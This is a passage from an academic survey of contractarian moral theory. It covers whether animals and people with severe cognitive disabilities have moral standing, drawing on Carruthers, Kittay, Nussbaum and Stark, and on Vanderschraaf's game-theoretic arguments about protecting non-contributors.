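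Serious human needs override this duty, and it covers only suffering that other people cannot avoid noticing. Farmers may use painful methods if they keep them out of sight, and laboratories may test detergents as well as medicines on animals. Carruthers accepts this even though he grants that cheaper meat and new kinds of shampoo are trivial benefits. He thinks people who object should be told, "If it upsets you, don't think about it," the same answer he would give people who are upset by unusual sexual practices.

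Carruthers admits that the appeal to feelings misses something. He imagines Astrid, an astronaut who has left the solar system and can never contact anyone again. Out of boredom, she ties her cat to the wall and uses it as a dartboard. This will never distress another person, but it still seems very wrong. If she threw darts at the *Mona Lisa* instead, Carruthers would regret her philistinism but would not say she had done anything wrong.

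In *Contractualism and Character*, a later chapter of the book, Carruthers argues that Astrid acts wrongly because she is cruel. People often act on feeling or habit, without time to calculate, so rational agents would agree to develop certain character traits as well as to follow rules. One of these traits is a ready sympathy for one another's suffering. Someone who tortures a cat for amusement lacks that sympathy and may treat people the same way. A kind person helps an animal for its own sake, but Carruthers thinks kindness is a virtue only because of how kind people treat other human beings.

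The appeal to character applies in private too, but it permits nearly as much. It rules out hurting an animal for fun, for no reason or for a trivial reason. For example, a driver acts wrongly if he hits a dog and leaves it howling by the road because he is late for the hairdresser. Farmhands and laboratory technicians have a better reason, which is earning a living, and Carruthers doubts that their work makes them less kind to people. They need only limit the pain they cause where they can do so without great sacrifice. He does not consider painless killing cruel, because he thinks animals have no long-term plans for death to interrupt. He criticises hunting for sport, but overall he would like to "roll back the tide" of concern for animals, which he believes distracts people from human hunger and pollution.

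Carruthers needs attitudes to animals and to people to be closely connected in Astrid's case but easy to separate in a farmhand's. To support the connection, he says in the later essay that an officer of a British animal charity told him of extensive evidence that people who are cruel to animals tend to be cruel to people. He gives no comparable evidence that farm work leaves a person's sympathy for people unharmed. He also thinks the connection depends on culture, and is strong in the West because people there keep pets and teach children kindness by telling them not to hurt the cat. Where people do neither, on his view, a man who slowly strangles a dog to improve the taste of its meat may not be showing cruelty, and so may do nothing wrong, even though the dog suffers just as much as it would in the West.

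### Human beings who are not rational agents

Infants and people with advanced dementia cannot think about the general adoption of a rule. If moral standing requires rational agency, they have none, but if they have standing without it, then lacking rational agency is not enough to exclude a hen. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases, though many dislike the name because it describes some human beings as marginal. The argument exposes an inconsistency but does not show how to resolve it, since one could also conclude that infants have no standing, though very few people are willing to.

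Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, thought the contractarian view of animals was hardly worth discussing because contractarianism is inadequate even for human beings. He argued that if morality consists of rules made by people with enough collective power to enforce them, it can exclude other people too.

Carruthers takes the problem seriously, because nobody will accept testing detergents on people with dementia. He first rejects some easier solutions. Rational agents might demand protection in case they become senile themselves, but some would rather die quickly in that condition. Carruthers also doubts that they would still be the same person once senile. Rawls had the parties choose on behalf of family lines, which would protect the children of all rational agents. But in Scanlon's version of contractarianism, people who know they will never have children might reasonably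 reject such a rule.

Carruthers then gives two arguments of his own. One is that a rule giving rights only to rational agents would create a slippery slope. No sharp boundary separates a baby from an adult, or ordinary old age from severe senility, so unscrupulous people could keep moving the line until it excluded anyone they thought stupid or deviant. The boundary between humans and other animals is much clearer, so people can exclude animals without endangering themselves.

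Carruthers also argues that rational agents who want peace will give all human beings the same basic rights, because doing otherwise would threaten social stability. Suppose the law protected children only as it protects property, out of respect for the parents who love them. If a parked car blocked the entrance to a mine and a man inside faced a five-day wait, he could reasonably destroy the car to get out, however much its owner loved it. No parent would accept the killing of a child for that reason. Parents would resist violently, and others would join them. Carruthers sees no similar danger in excluding pets, because he thinks people are less attached to pets than to relatives, and that attachment to pets is not found in every society.

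Some societies have practised infanticide without becoming unstable or generally violent. Carruthers replies that these societies relied on traditional beliefs that modern people no longer accept without question, and that most of them were close to starvation. But long-lasting slave societies also denied basic rights to some human beings, so it seems too strong to say that doing so leads to disaster.

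Carruthers insists that his theory does not make infants second-class members of the moral community, because they have the same rights as anyone else, but the reason they have those rights is still troubling. Although he is a contractualist, his stability argument appeals to bargaining power. Infants have standing because adults would fight for them, so an infant whom nobody loved would have to rely on the general rule that other parents had secured for their own children.

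### Do his premises prove more than he wants?

David Boonin-Vail (1994), in *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, accepts Carruthers's arguments for the sake of discussion and tries to show that they imply that factory farming is wrong. He begins with people's feelings about it. Someone behind the veil doesn't know whether she will enjoy cheap meat or be tormented by the thought of how farmers produce it. Banning factory farms might mean she eats tomato sauce instead of meat sauce, while permitting them might cause her great distress. She would choose the ban even if the farms were out of sight, because telling her not to think about them would not stop her from doing so.

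Boonin-Vail argues that she would not ban private homosexual acts for the same reason, since gay people would lose far more from the ban than others would gain. But he recognises that counting distress in this way might condemn other private acts that most people think harmless. He sees this as a possible objection to Carruthers's theory, not to his own reading of it.

His criticism of the argument from character is more damaging. Most farmhands can choose between jobs, so they don't have to hurt animals to earn a living. Even if some do have to, rational agents could prefer an economy that offered those farmhands other work, and only people who wanted to hurt animals would miss the old jobs. Carruthers also overlooks the customers. Someone who chooses meat lasagne over vegetable lasagne isn't earning a living, and paying someone else to cause the suffering doesn't make the motive less trivial.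 Carruthers could reply that buying meat shows less about a person's character than hurting an animal does. That is plausible for customers who know nothing about the farm, but less so for customers who know about it.

Boonin-Vail also argues that Carruthers cannot give infants direct standing while denying it to animals. In both cases, rational agents want people to care about a being for its own sake because this benefits rational agents. If that is enough to give infants direct standing, it should be enough for animals too. Otherwise, both have only indirect standing.

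Carruthers can answer part of this. His agents give infants actual rights, because nothing weaker would keep the peace, but they ask people only to be sympathetic towards animals. This may justify stronger protection for infants, but it does not show that infants matter in their own right while animals matter only for the sake of others, since on his account the protections for both depend on the interests of rational agents.

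### Hiding the parties' species

People who want to protect animals have their own reasons to look for a contract argument. Garner (2012), in *Much Ado About Nothing?*, observes that such an argument would add to the existing ones from rights and utility, and that contract theories have dominated debates about justice.

Donald VanDeVeer proposed in 1979 that Rawls's parties should not know which species they will belong to. Brian Barry, in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, imagines the parties negotiating aboard the ark and asks whether such a meeting is much more far-fetched than one of everyone who will ever live. A party who might turn out to be either the farmer or any of the thousand hens on a farm would carefully consider the rules for keeping hens.

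Rowlands, in *Animal Rights*, uses Rawls's own reasoning to support hiding species and rationality behind the veil of ignorance. Rawls hides people's talents and social class because nobody has done anything to deserve them, and Rowlands argues that the same is true of being human or rational. The parties must be able to reason while they choose, but they need not assume that they will be able to reason afterwards. The organisation Animal Ethics makes a similar point against Carruthers, arguing that the people who frame a contract need not be the only ones who benefit from it.

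Carruthers replies that the veil of ignorance should hide only features that people widely agree are morally irrelevant, and most people think species is relevant. By that test, a society of convinced racists would not have to hide race. Carruthers can answer that in Scanlon's version of contractarianism the victims of racism would veto racist rules, but this does not help a being that cannot veto anything.

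Carruthers has a more serious worry about motivation. He sees morality as something human beings constructed so that they could live together. If it gave equal standing to creatures that cannot take part in such an agreement, he thinks it would no longer be clear where morality comes from or why anyone should care about it. Rowlands can reasonably reply that people care about fairness as well as peace, but this makes his theory contractualist, as VanDeVeer's proposal is too. The farmers know they are not hens, so the rules they would choose without that knowledge give them no selfish reason to open the cages.

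### Standing by agreement

Andrew I. Cohen's *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts* (2008) stays closer to contractarianism, using a distinction that he largely owes to the philosopher Christopher Morris. Beings have primary standing if they can agree to restrain themselves in return for the same restraint from others. They can then give secondary standing to beings that cannot make agreements, by accepting duties owed directly to them. Bob might win this kind of standing for Rosko by refusing to deal with Jane on any other terms.

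Secondary standing comes in degrees, depending on how many people it binds, how many of an animal's interests it covers, and how easily it is outweighed. Cohen expects people to agree on rules that favour humans when interests conflict, and these rules may give some species no standing at all. People might owe nothing to a Gila monster, a venomous lizard, but still forbid its pointless destruction because its saliva contains compounds useful for treating diabetes.

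Cohen's theory remains contractarian because the parties bargain for what they want. They want more than Gauthier assumed, as Eggers suggested they might. Animals still get only as much protection as their supporters can win.

In 2013, Julia Tanner granted that secondary standing might be direct, but objected that it is fragile and conflicts with common moral beliefs. If people stopped caring about dogs, dogs could lose their standing although nothing about them had changed. A contractarian might reply that everyone's standing is fragile, since Strong may one day stop needing Weak. But Weak can try to make himself useful again, or find some matches, while Rosko can do very little to keep people interested in him.

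### Two tiers

Contractarians could also use a contract for human beings and a different theory for animals. Robert Nozick discussed a similar scheme under the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It would forbid sacrificing human beings for the benefit of others, but allow people to sacrifice animals when the total benefit was greater than the loss. Nozick doubted that utilitarianism was adequate even for animals. The contract version replaces Kantianism with an agreement among human beings.

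This scheme would protect animals much better than Carruthers's does. A laboratory could infect mice to develop an important medicine, but could not blind rabbits to test a new shampoo. To keep hens in cages, a farmer would have to show that people gained more from cheap eggs than the hens lost, which would often be difficult.

But only the upper tier is contractarian. The agreement among human beings gives the farmers no reason to count a hen's suffering, so the reason must come from outside it. Anyone who accepts such a reason has given up the claim that all moral duties come from mutual advantage. The two tiers can also conflict, since human beings might agree that a farmer may do as he likes with his own hens. The scheme would then need another rule to decide which tier takes priority.

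A two-tier view also has to place infants in one tier or the other. If the upper tier is only for rational agents, infants belong in the lower one, and researchers could sacrifice an infant whenever the benefit to others was large enough. If the upper tier is for all human beings, the view's defenders must explain why being human matters so much. They could borrow Carruthers's explanation, but it depends on what adults would do if anyone threatened their children.

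## Can reciprocity include people with severe cognitive disabilities?

Carruthers's explanation protects disabled people only because others would fight for them. Some philosophers have looked for a more secure basis in what disabled people themselves contribute. Many disabled people contribute a good deal when others let them. *Justice through Trust* (Silvers and Francis 2005) cites American figures showing that people with cognitive impairments in ordinary jobs earned about four times as much as similarly disabled people in sheltered workshops, which employ disabled people separately. Part of the gap may reflect whom ordinary employers chose to hire, but it suggests that many people in the workshops could have produced more elsewhere.

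The hard case is someone whose disability would prevent them from contributing under any feasible arrangement. Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, calls such a disability absolute. It keeps a person from taking part even in a society that is willing to adapt and uses the best available technology. Her examples are people with severe brain or spinal injuries who can barely move or communicate.

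Gauthier's test requires a net contribution, so it excludes more people than a test that requires only some contribution. Someone who adds one sack to the harvest but needs two to live would fail Gauthier's test because he consumes more than he adds.

### Giving and needing

In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), the philosopher Allen Buchanan contrasted two views of who has a claim on what a society produces. According to justice as reciprocity, only people who contribute, or could contribute, to the cooperative surplus have a right to a share of social resources. According to subject-centred justice, people have basic rights because of something about themselves, such as their needs, whether or not they can help or harm anyone.

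Reciprocity can be motivated by fairness as well as self-interest. Gauthier's farmers exclude their neighbour because they would gain nothing by including him. Fair-minded farmers might exclude him too, if they thought that people owe a return only to those who have done something for them. Either way he has no claim, even in a rich society where a little grain would help him greatly.

Justice as reciprocity may seem more plausible than it is because people confuse it with the weaker idea that only those who contribute to a shared business have a claim to its profits. Allen Buchanan finds the weaker idea plausible, but points out that everyone could still have a right to a basic minimum, which justice as reciprocity denies. If all moral rights depended on contribution, he adds, using a non-contributor in experiments on pain or bronzing him to make a statue would not violate his rights.

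He also argues that people partly decide who can contribute when they choose how to cooperate. Someone with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to work in a society that relies on written instructions and contracts, but may have little trouble among hunter-gatherers. More capable people often gain from a complex economy, and they may exclude others to protect those gains as well as to protect the people they exclude.

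Suppose two farmers and their neighbour would grow 9 sacks, or 3 each, using a simple method that all three can follow. Using a complicated method that the neighbour can't follow, the two farmers would grow 10 sacks, or 5 each. They choose the complicated method, which makes him unable to contribute. Allen Buchanan thinks we can ask whether that choice was just, but that we can't answer using justice as reciprocity, because it only covers what contributors to a given scheme owe one another.

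A contractarian could reply that the farmers do better with the complicated method, so they have no reason to give it up. This reply is consistent, but it means that the farmers helped make the neighbour unable to contribute and then treat his inability as a reason to owe him nothing.

This argument helps people who could contribute to some workable scheme. It does not help someone who could not contribute to any.

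### Kittay on dependency

Eva Kittay writes as a philosopher and as the mother of Sesha, who has profound cognitive disabilities. In *Love's Labor* (1999), she objects to picturing society as an association of free and independent equals, since everyone begins life helpless and many end it that way. Rawls assumes that all citizens are "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life" and postpones the question of what society owes those who are not. In a passage that Stark quotes in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, Kittay insists that a theory meant to include everyone must deal with dependency from the beginning.

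Postponing the question also leaves out carers, most of whom are women. A carer may work hard all her life and still be unable to bargain on equal terms, because someone else's needs have to come first. Kittay proposes a principle she calls *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother while the mother looks after her baby, who doesn't repay either of them. Under this principle, society should similarly support carers so that they can look after people who can't support them in return.

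Contractarians can accept part of this, because carers contribute and a society that exploits them may run short of them. But this gives others a reason to pay for Sesha's care only if they need the cooperation of someone who wants her to have it. Kittay's own reason is that everyone is "some mother's child" and has needed another person's care. On her view, Sesha's standing comes from a human relationship rather than from anything she can do or give. It is less clear how this applies to a disabled person whose family has abandoned him, although he too must have had someone's care to survive infancy.

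### Nussbaum's alternative

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that contract theorists confuse the people who choose the principles of justice with the people the principles are for. People who lack the reasoning ability to choose principles can still benefit from them. The parties to the contract also expect to gain from cooperation, which gives them a motive to leave out anyone whose care would take more resources than they produce. Nussbaum thinks people live together for other reasons too, including concern for one another and a desire to live justly.

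Martha Nussbaum starts instead from capabilities, the things a person is able to do and be. Her list of ten includes living a life of normal length, being healthy, forming attachments, playing and having some control over one's surroundings. She argues that a just society guarantees everyone a minimum level of each, whatever they produce. Equal incomes would not be enough, because a wheelchair user may need more money than other people to get around equally well.

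Some people can't reach the minimum for every capability. Nussbaum thinks society should bring someone like Sesha as close to it as possible, with a guardian acting for her where necessary. But Nussbaum doesn't regard life in a permanent vegetative state as a human life in any meaningful sense, so her theory also excludes some human beings.

In Allen Buchanan's terms, this is a subject-centred theory. It gives the neighbour a claim to grain regardless of what he can do in return, but it may not give the farmers a reason to accept that claim. Stark, in *Respecting Human Dignity*, describes a tension between the liberal commitment to justify principles to the rational citizens who live under them and the commitment to do justice to people who are not rational agents. Nussbaum hopes for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks accept her list for their own reasons. That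 may persuade farmers who already care about their neighbour, but it gives the others little reason to accept his claim.

Silvers and Francis object that theories of care and capability treat disabled people as passive recipients. They also expect that people will resent handing over resources if they get nothing back. They may be right, but resentment doesn't show that a transfer is unjust, since people also resent many just taxes.

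### Wider kinds of return

In *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability*, Becker (2005) argued for keeping reciprocity but understanding it more broadly. According to his encyclopedia article *Reciprocity*, to reciprocate is to return good in proportion to the good received, but philosophers disagree about how to measure this.

Whether someone can reciprocate depends heavily on how the return is measured. If the farmers give their neighbour a sack of grain, he may never be able to return something of equal value, but he might make an equal sacrifice by minding their children for an afternoon. People can also reciprocate by passing a good on to someone else, as parents do when they give their children the care they once received.

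If reciprocity is measured by sacrifice, it includes many people who would fail Gauthier's test, but it still excludes anyone who can't make any return. Others might care for such a person to repay the care they received as infants. But they would owe that debt to the people who looked after them, so they would have only an indirect duty concerning the disabled person.

Silvers and Francis credit Becker with exploring the further argument that people who don't know whether they will be strong or weak have reason to agree on rules that protect the weak. This works much like insurance. Suppose each of ten farmers has a one in ten chance of an injury that would leave him unable to work and in need of 2 sacks of grain a year. They can cover the expected need if each puts 0.2 sacks a year into a common store. But someone born unable to work is certain to need the grain, so his fair premium would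 be 2 sacks, and he has none. The farmers might also insure against having a disabled child, but this would protect only the children of people in the scheme.

### Trust instead of bargaining

Silvers and Francis think that picturing the social contract as a bargain leads contract theorists to exclude disabled people. On their own account, people first come to trust one another, and their terms of cooperation develop out of that trust. Following Baier, they define trust as accepting another person's power over something one cares about, confident that the person won't use it to do harm.

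Trusting someone doesn't require skill at bargaining. Small children and dogs can trust people, and Silvers and Francis say that Sesha clearly can too, and that she withdraws her trust when someone doesn't deserve it.

One argument for including people with severe cognitive disabilities is that people who can't reward or punish anyone have a special part in building trust. A stranger deciding whether to rely on a man learns more from how he treats someone who can do nothing for him than from his honesty with people who could punish him. Treating that person well can therefore lead others to cooperate with him later. This is called indirect reciprocity, because the return comes from third parties.

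Trust also helps explain injustices that have little to do with dividing goods. Silvers and Francis mention a wheelchair user in Tennessee whom officials jailed because he failed to crawl back up the courthouse stairs after a recess. A larger income would not have remedied this, and people who heard about it had reason to trust the courts less.

Their account includes nearly everyone. They expressly exclude only people in very deep comas or persistent vegetative states, who presumably can't trust.

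Beaudry, in *Disability and Contractual Expectations*, considers this the best contractarian case for including people with severe intellectual disabilities, but thinks it may involve confusing two kinds of trust. Someone who leaves a purse on a busy metro platform can "trust" that it will disappear, because she can predict what people will do. Cooperation may need only that kind of confidence. But when a disabled woman trusts her carer, she expects him to care about her interests.

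Beaudry's objection is strong. Slave owners could rely on one another in business despite knowing how the others treated their slaves, because they drew a clear line between people who counted and people who didn't. Even if people judge a man's character by how he treats the powerless, they could watch how he treats his dog. A disabled person would then matter as a test of other people's honesty, and another test might work as well. Beaudry makes a similar point about the suggestion that disabled people contribute by creating jobs for carers, since making yoga mats could also create jobs.

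Self-interested people would have a stronger reason to care for the powerless if others shunned anyone who neglected them, an idea Peter Vanderschraaf has modelled as a game. But they would first need a reason to adopt this shunning rule rather than one that protects only contributors.

### Contributing to mutual respect

Christie Hartley's 2009 work broadens the idea of cooperation. She argues that a just society depends on relations of mutual respect as well as on material goods, and that people can contribute to those relations by engaging with others. A person can do this by recognising and responding to others, even without words.

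Hartley's view includes many people who will never hold a job, and probably Sesha, but it excludes people who can't engage with anyone. A person's standing still depends on what she can give, even if no one could sell it. Dogs also respond to people, so Hartley's view again faces the argument from marginal cases. Hartley has to explain why Rosko doesn't qualify or accept that he does.

Cook makes a similar proposal based on the capacity to share goals, which children and many disabled people have even if they can't make agreements. He calls this "permissive inclusion", because it relaxes the conditions for taking part as an equal. He rejects "differential inclusion", which includes people on separate terms, because he thinks it gives them a lower status.

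Beaudry finds many arguments of this kind convincing for people with less severe disabilities. He worries that theorists will present every disabled person as an active participant, when some people's most important relationships consist largely of being cared for. Someone who can't respond to others at all would also be excluded, however broadly theorists define participation.

### Keeping the contract without requiring a contribution

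Stark bases the claims of non-contributors on need. Rawls's parties first choose principles of justice in the original position. They then learn more about their society and write a constitution. Stark keeps the assumption that everyone can cooperate fully while the parties choose principles, but drops it when they write the constitution. They must then consider that they may be unable to contribute, so they guarantee a social minimum that covers needs such as food, shelter, clothing and transport. They make it as generous as the difference principle allows. A party who represents someone unable to reason acts as that person's trustee.

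Stark has two reasons for not dropping the assumption from the start. First, the difference principle would then ignore whether people helped to produce the goods it distributes and whether they had unusual needs, and she thinks both matter. Second, the economist Kenneth Arrow warned that the principle could reduce everyone else to poverty by requiring them to pay for treatments that barely keep people alive. In her 2009 paper, she adds that contractarians want to prevent people from exploiting those they cooperate with, so they must give some weight to who contributes.

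Stark's proposal covers even people who can't trust or engage with anyone, and it requires nothing from them in return. But the contributors still settle their own terms first, which Kittay objected to. Stark answers that nobody can decide how much to give non-contributors without knowing how large the surplus will be, and that the parties can revise the earlier principles later.

Stark accepts that the parties might have to reconsider the difference principle if it left too little for adequate care. In the earlier example, the principle gave the two farmers 7 and 6 sacks, because the better farmer would work less hard if he kept less. Taxing him to feed the neighbour would weaken his reason to work, so the grain would come, directly or indirectly, out of the other farmer's 6. If the parties may not reduce the worst-off contributor's share, the neighbour may get nothing.

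Lim, in *An Incomplete Inclusion of Non-Cooperators into a Rawlsian Theory of Justice*, objects that Stark has no standard for an adequate minimum. Rawls's standard depends on the aims of people who can cooperate fully, so it does not fit people who can't. If the parties are told to make the minimum as high as possible, they still won't know when it is high enough. Lim doubts that they could find a standard, given how much people disagree about what makes a life good. Nussbaum's list, an obvious candidate, would face the same disagreement. Stark also follows Rawls in setting health care aside, although some disabled people need daily therapy to be even minimally comfortable.

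Stark (2009) also distinguishes two senses of mutual advantage. Both require all contributors to benefit, but only the strict sense rules out benefits to anyone else; the relaxed sense allows them. Suppose the farmers, who would grow 4 and 2 sacks alone, keep 5.5 and 3.5 of the 10 they grow together and give their neighbour 1. Each farmer still gains 1.5 sacks by cooperating, so the arrangement is mutually advantageous in the relaxed sense.

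Farmers who did worse together than alone might stop cooperating, so a workable scheme has to benefit them, but it can benefit others too. They can feed their neighbour and still gain from cooperating. But each would have another half a sack if they didn't feed him, so they need a reason to do it other than their own advantage.

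## Can self-interest sustain rules that protect non-contributors?

The farmers would have a selfish reason to feed their neighbour if each of them would lose more by refusing than the half a sack they give up by helping. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf argues that a rule can create such a loss. If people stop cooperating with anyone who abandons the helpless, even an egoist may do better by helping.

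Vanderschraaf replies to the Vulnerability Objection, which says that justice as mutual advantage denies protection to people who contribute nothing to the cooperative surplus. Critics such as Nussbaum conclude that a theory of justice with this result is inadequate, while Gauthier accepted the result and kept the theory. Vanderschraaf agrees with the critics that a theory of justice must give vulnerable people something, but holds that justice as mutual advantage does so.

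### The assumption behind the objection

Vanderschraaf calls people vulnerable if they cannot add to the surplus through their own efforts. Everyone is vulnerable in infancy and even during sleep, but Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, notes that very few societies hold that people lose their claims to justice while they sleep. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, makes the definition more precise by considering a person's net contribution, as Gauthier did. Obeying the law counts as a contribution, but others will give something in return for it only if the person could do serious damage by breaking the law. The hard cases are therefore people whose net contribution is negative throughout their lives.

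In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), Vanderschraaf argues that the critics take for granted a "Contribution Requirement", under which only people who contribute to the surplus are owed a share of it. In his book *Strategic Justice* (2019), he sets out his own requirements for mutual advantage. People's interests must partly conflict, and all contributors must do better under the rules than they would if nobody followed them. Each person must also expect to lose by breaking the rules, and expect others to keep the rules towards her if she keeps them.

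These conditions cover people who do their part and people who refuse, but not people who are unable to contribute. A society could therefore adopt the rule that everyone contributes if they can and that only those who refuse lose their share. Vanderschraaf thinks that without the Contribution Requirement the theory may even include too many beings, since its rules might protect embryos and some nonhuman creatures. But the conditions permit such rules without requiring them, and are equally compatible with feeding the neighbour, feeding his hen as well, or feeding neither.

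### The Provider-Recipient Game

Vanderschraaf constructs the Indefinitely Repeated Provider-Recipient Game to show that self-interested people could keep a rule of sharing with everyone. In each round, every member of a community is either active or inactive, and members are paired and assigned roles at random. One member of each pair, the provider, produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the other. Only active members can be providers.

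An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the whole good, so the provider has a reason to offer him something. An inactive recipient has to take whatever the provider gives him, so in that round he is in the same position as the farmers' neighbour without his matches.

Under Vanderschraaf's rule, providers give half to any innocent person, active or inactive, and nothing to a guilty one. People become guilty by offering an innocent person less than half. Inactive people stay innocent because they have never refused anyone. Active recipients accept offers from innocent providers but reject every offer from a guilty one. Someone who keeps the whole good when he meets an inactive person gains once, but afterwards other providers give him nothing and active recipients destroy what he produces.

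Most members are sometimes providers and sometimes inactive. Vanderschraaf shows that these members all do better if providers share with everyone than if providers share only with active recipients. He also shows that even a member who meets only inactive people whenever he is a provider gains from the rule if he is inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

That number is 1 − 1/√2, and a simple calculation produces it. Suppose a person's satisfaction rises with the square root of his share, so that half a good is worth about 0.71 of a whole one, and suppose that he is a provider whenever he is not inactive. Sharing costs him 0.29 each time he provides and brings him 0.71 each time he is inactive. If he is inactive for a fraction p of the time, he gains overall when

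0.71p > 0.29(1 − p),

which means that p must be greater than 0.29. If half a good were worth exactly half as much as a whole one, he would have to be inactive more than half the time. So the rule is attractive partly because people value the first half of a good more than the second.

### When giving aid is stable

A simpler calculation shows how the punishment works. Suppose each provider gains b per round from cooperating with other providers, and gives up c per round to help people who can give nothing back. A gain in the next round is worth d times as much as the same gain now, where d is less than 1. If a provider refuses to help, all the other providers stop cooperating with him after that round.

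A provider who always helps gets b − c in every round, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − d) in total. One who refuses gets b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when

(b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b, or c ≤ db.

With b = 3 and d = 0.9, providers will accept any loss up to 2.7. The two farmers each gain 2 sacks by cooperating and give up only half a sack to feed their neighbour, so they would follow the rule even if they valued next year's grain only a quarter as much as this year's.

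A rule of giving no aid is stable too. If nobody punishes refusal, a provider who helps anyway loses c in every round and gets nothing in return. Providers also do better under this rule. With b = 3, d = 0.9 and c = 1, a provider's total is 20 if everyone helps and 30 if nobody does.

The threat gives each provider a reason to obey the rule, but it does not explain why providers would have this rule rather than another. The formula would be the same if the rule required them to throw a sack of grain into the river every year. As in the reply to the Foole, repeated play can make many patterns of behaviour stable, a result game theorists call the folk theorem.

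The punishment also has to be believable. If one of only two farmers refuses to feed the neighbour, the other can punish him only by giving up their joint harvest, which would leave both worse off. In a large community, people can avoid an offender and work with someone else, but only if they know who the offenders are. In computer simulations in *Covenants and reputations* (Vanderschraaf 2007), fear for their reputation did not effectively deter people from breaking agreements when news of offences spread only by private communication. The problem is probably worse when the victim cannot speak, because he cannot tell anyone who refused him.

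### Is a possibility enough?

How far the game answers the Vulnerability Objection depends on what the critics are claiming. Van Schoelandt thinks that a single example is enough to refute the claim that a system of mutual advantage cannot possibly protect vulnerable people, and that Vanderschraaf has provided one.

Critics may instead claim that such protection for vulnerable people is merely contingent, since it depends on the circumstances. Van Schoelandt agrees that defenders of mutual advantage cannot guarantee protection, but thinks they should argue that a guarantee is too much to demand from a conception of justice. Another worry is that protection is possible but improbable. Van Schoelandt treats this as a matter for further research into what makes societies more or less likely to include vulnerable people, and what makes people vulnerable or able to cooperate.

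In *The silver bullet*, Jeppe von Platz (2022) argues that Vanderschraaf's result does not answer the objection. The game shows that justice as mutual advantage can include concern for the vulnerable in some situations. According to the objection, justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations, and one favourable example cannot establish that justice as mutual advantage meets this requirement.

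Van Schoelandt's answer about guarantees has some force, because in most theories what people owe one another depends on circumstances. A village with no spare grain may have no duty to give any away. But in Vanderschraaf's game, the neighbour's claim depends on whether the village punishes those who refuse to help. Two villages could differ only in this, with the same harvest and the same number of people in need. If justice is whatever stable and mutually advantageous rules a village has, the neighbour has a claim only in the village that punishes. Von Platz is right that this is not what most people mean when they say that justice protects the weak.

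Vanderschraaf narrows down the stable rules by requiring that people not have to renegotiate their agreement whenever the size of the surplus changes. According to Eriksson, equal sharing passes this test, but so do other arrangements. Vanderschraaf says he has shown that self-interested people can agree to share equally, not that they will.

Van Schoelandt also notes, but sets aside, the difference between receiving the benefits of justice and being owed them. The providers might feed the neighbour only because they owe it to one another to keep the rule. He would then get his grain, but their duty concerning him would be indirect, like Jane's duty concerning Rosko.

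### Why not leave out the permanently disabled?

Eriksson accepts that people who are sometimes inactive gain from a rule that protects them at those times. She objects that Vanderschraaf compares sharing with everyone to sharing only with people who are currently active, and overlooks a third rule, sharing with everyone except people who are permanently unable to contribute. Contributors would prefer this rule because they would keep their own protection and the same surplus would go to fewer people.

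Vanderschraaf's game could exclude permanently inactive people if providers stopped treating refusal to help them as an offence and everything else stayed the same. Eriksson therefore thinks the important case is a person whose own share of inactive time approaches 1, rather than a provider who often meets inactive people. The game doesn't explain why others would want to keep such a person in the arrangement.

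Vanderschraaf could reply that people grow up with their rules rather than choosing them, and that where everyone already punishes those who refuse to help, no single provider gains by refusing. This explains well how a generous rule could last. But the contributors could change the rule together, and all of them would gain. Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* ("Justice as Mutual Advantage"), considers two selfish reasons they might have for keeping it.

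Self-interested contributors might accept rules that protect non-contributors because they can't tell who is permanently unable to contribute, or because checking everyone costs more than it saves. Eriksson thinks both reasons usually fail. Severe disabilities are often easy to recognise, and many policies already direct resources specifically to disabled people, so a government could abolish those policies. Her argument is strongest for this kind of support and weaker for services such as emergency treatment, where contributors might reasonably fear that a hospital that checked would turn them away by mistake.

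Vanderschraaf, like Lehning, objected to the rights that Gauthier had built into the starting point of the bargain. Eriksson also argues that Vanderschraaf does something similar himself when he asks people to contribute only if they can. That is an attractive moral principle, but self-interested contributors have no reason to adopt it instead of one that requires an actual contribution.

This criticism assumes that the members are egoists, though Van Schoelandt points out that Vanderschraaf's account also allows for altruism and concern for a community. Altruistic members might well prefer the generous rule. But then their concern for the vulnerable explains why they choose it, and the punishments only stop less generous people from opting out.

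Eriksson thinks the theory may work better as an explanation of why people feel they should share with the vulnerable. Over human evolution, sharing with people in need was generally advantageous, and working out who would recover may not have been worth the trouble. That could explain why people feel this way even towards someone who will never contribute. But it would not give an egoist a reason to share with someone they know will never contribute.

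### Insurance

The most persuasive part of Vanderschraaf's reply is the insurance argument, which relies on everyone's risk of becoming disabled. Robert Sugden had worked out a similar case in an earlier book. His Mutual Aid Game is based on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker was too sick or injured to work, the others took up a collection for him.

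In each round of Sugden's game, one worker, chosen at random, is sick, and the others decide whether to pay. The rule is that they pay only for a sick worker in good standing. Everyone starts in good standing. A worker loses good standing by failing to pay when he should, and regains it by paying the next time he should. If the game is likely enough to continue, paying is in each worker's interest.

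The argument also covers people who have become permanently unable to help or harm anyone. When a worker loses the use of his limbs after contributing for ten years, the others have a selfish reason to keep supporting him. If they abandoned him, none of them could rely on the scheme when they became helpless themselves. Van Schoelandt similarly argues that justice must require commercial insurance companies to pay out, because justice includes keeping contracts.

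None of this helps someone disabled from birth, who, as in the example of the ten farmers, could not pay a fair premium. The others gain nothing by covering him, because they already know they were not born disabled. Asking what insurance they would have wanted before they knew this would put them behind something like Rawls's veil of ignorance, which self-interest gives them no reason to accept. People with a known hereditary illness face a milder version of the problem, since others will want to charge them more or exclude them.

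Sugden represents Vanderschraaf's idea by adding members who fall sick as often as the others but can never pay, and by treating them as always in good standing. Suppose there are ten members, each payment is £1, and a pound is worth twice as much to a sick person as to a healthy one. If all ten can pay, the scheme is worth an average of 90p per round to each member. If two can never pay but still receive help, it is worth 50p to each of the other eight, which is better than having no scheme but less than the 70p they would get by leaving the two out. If five can never pay, including them leaves each contributor 10p worse off than having no scheme.

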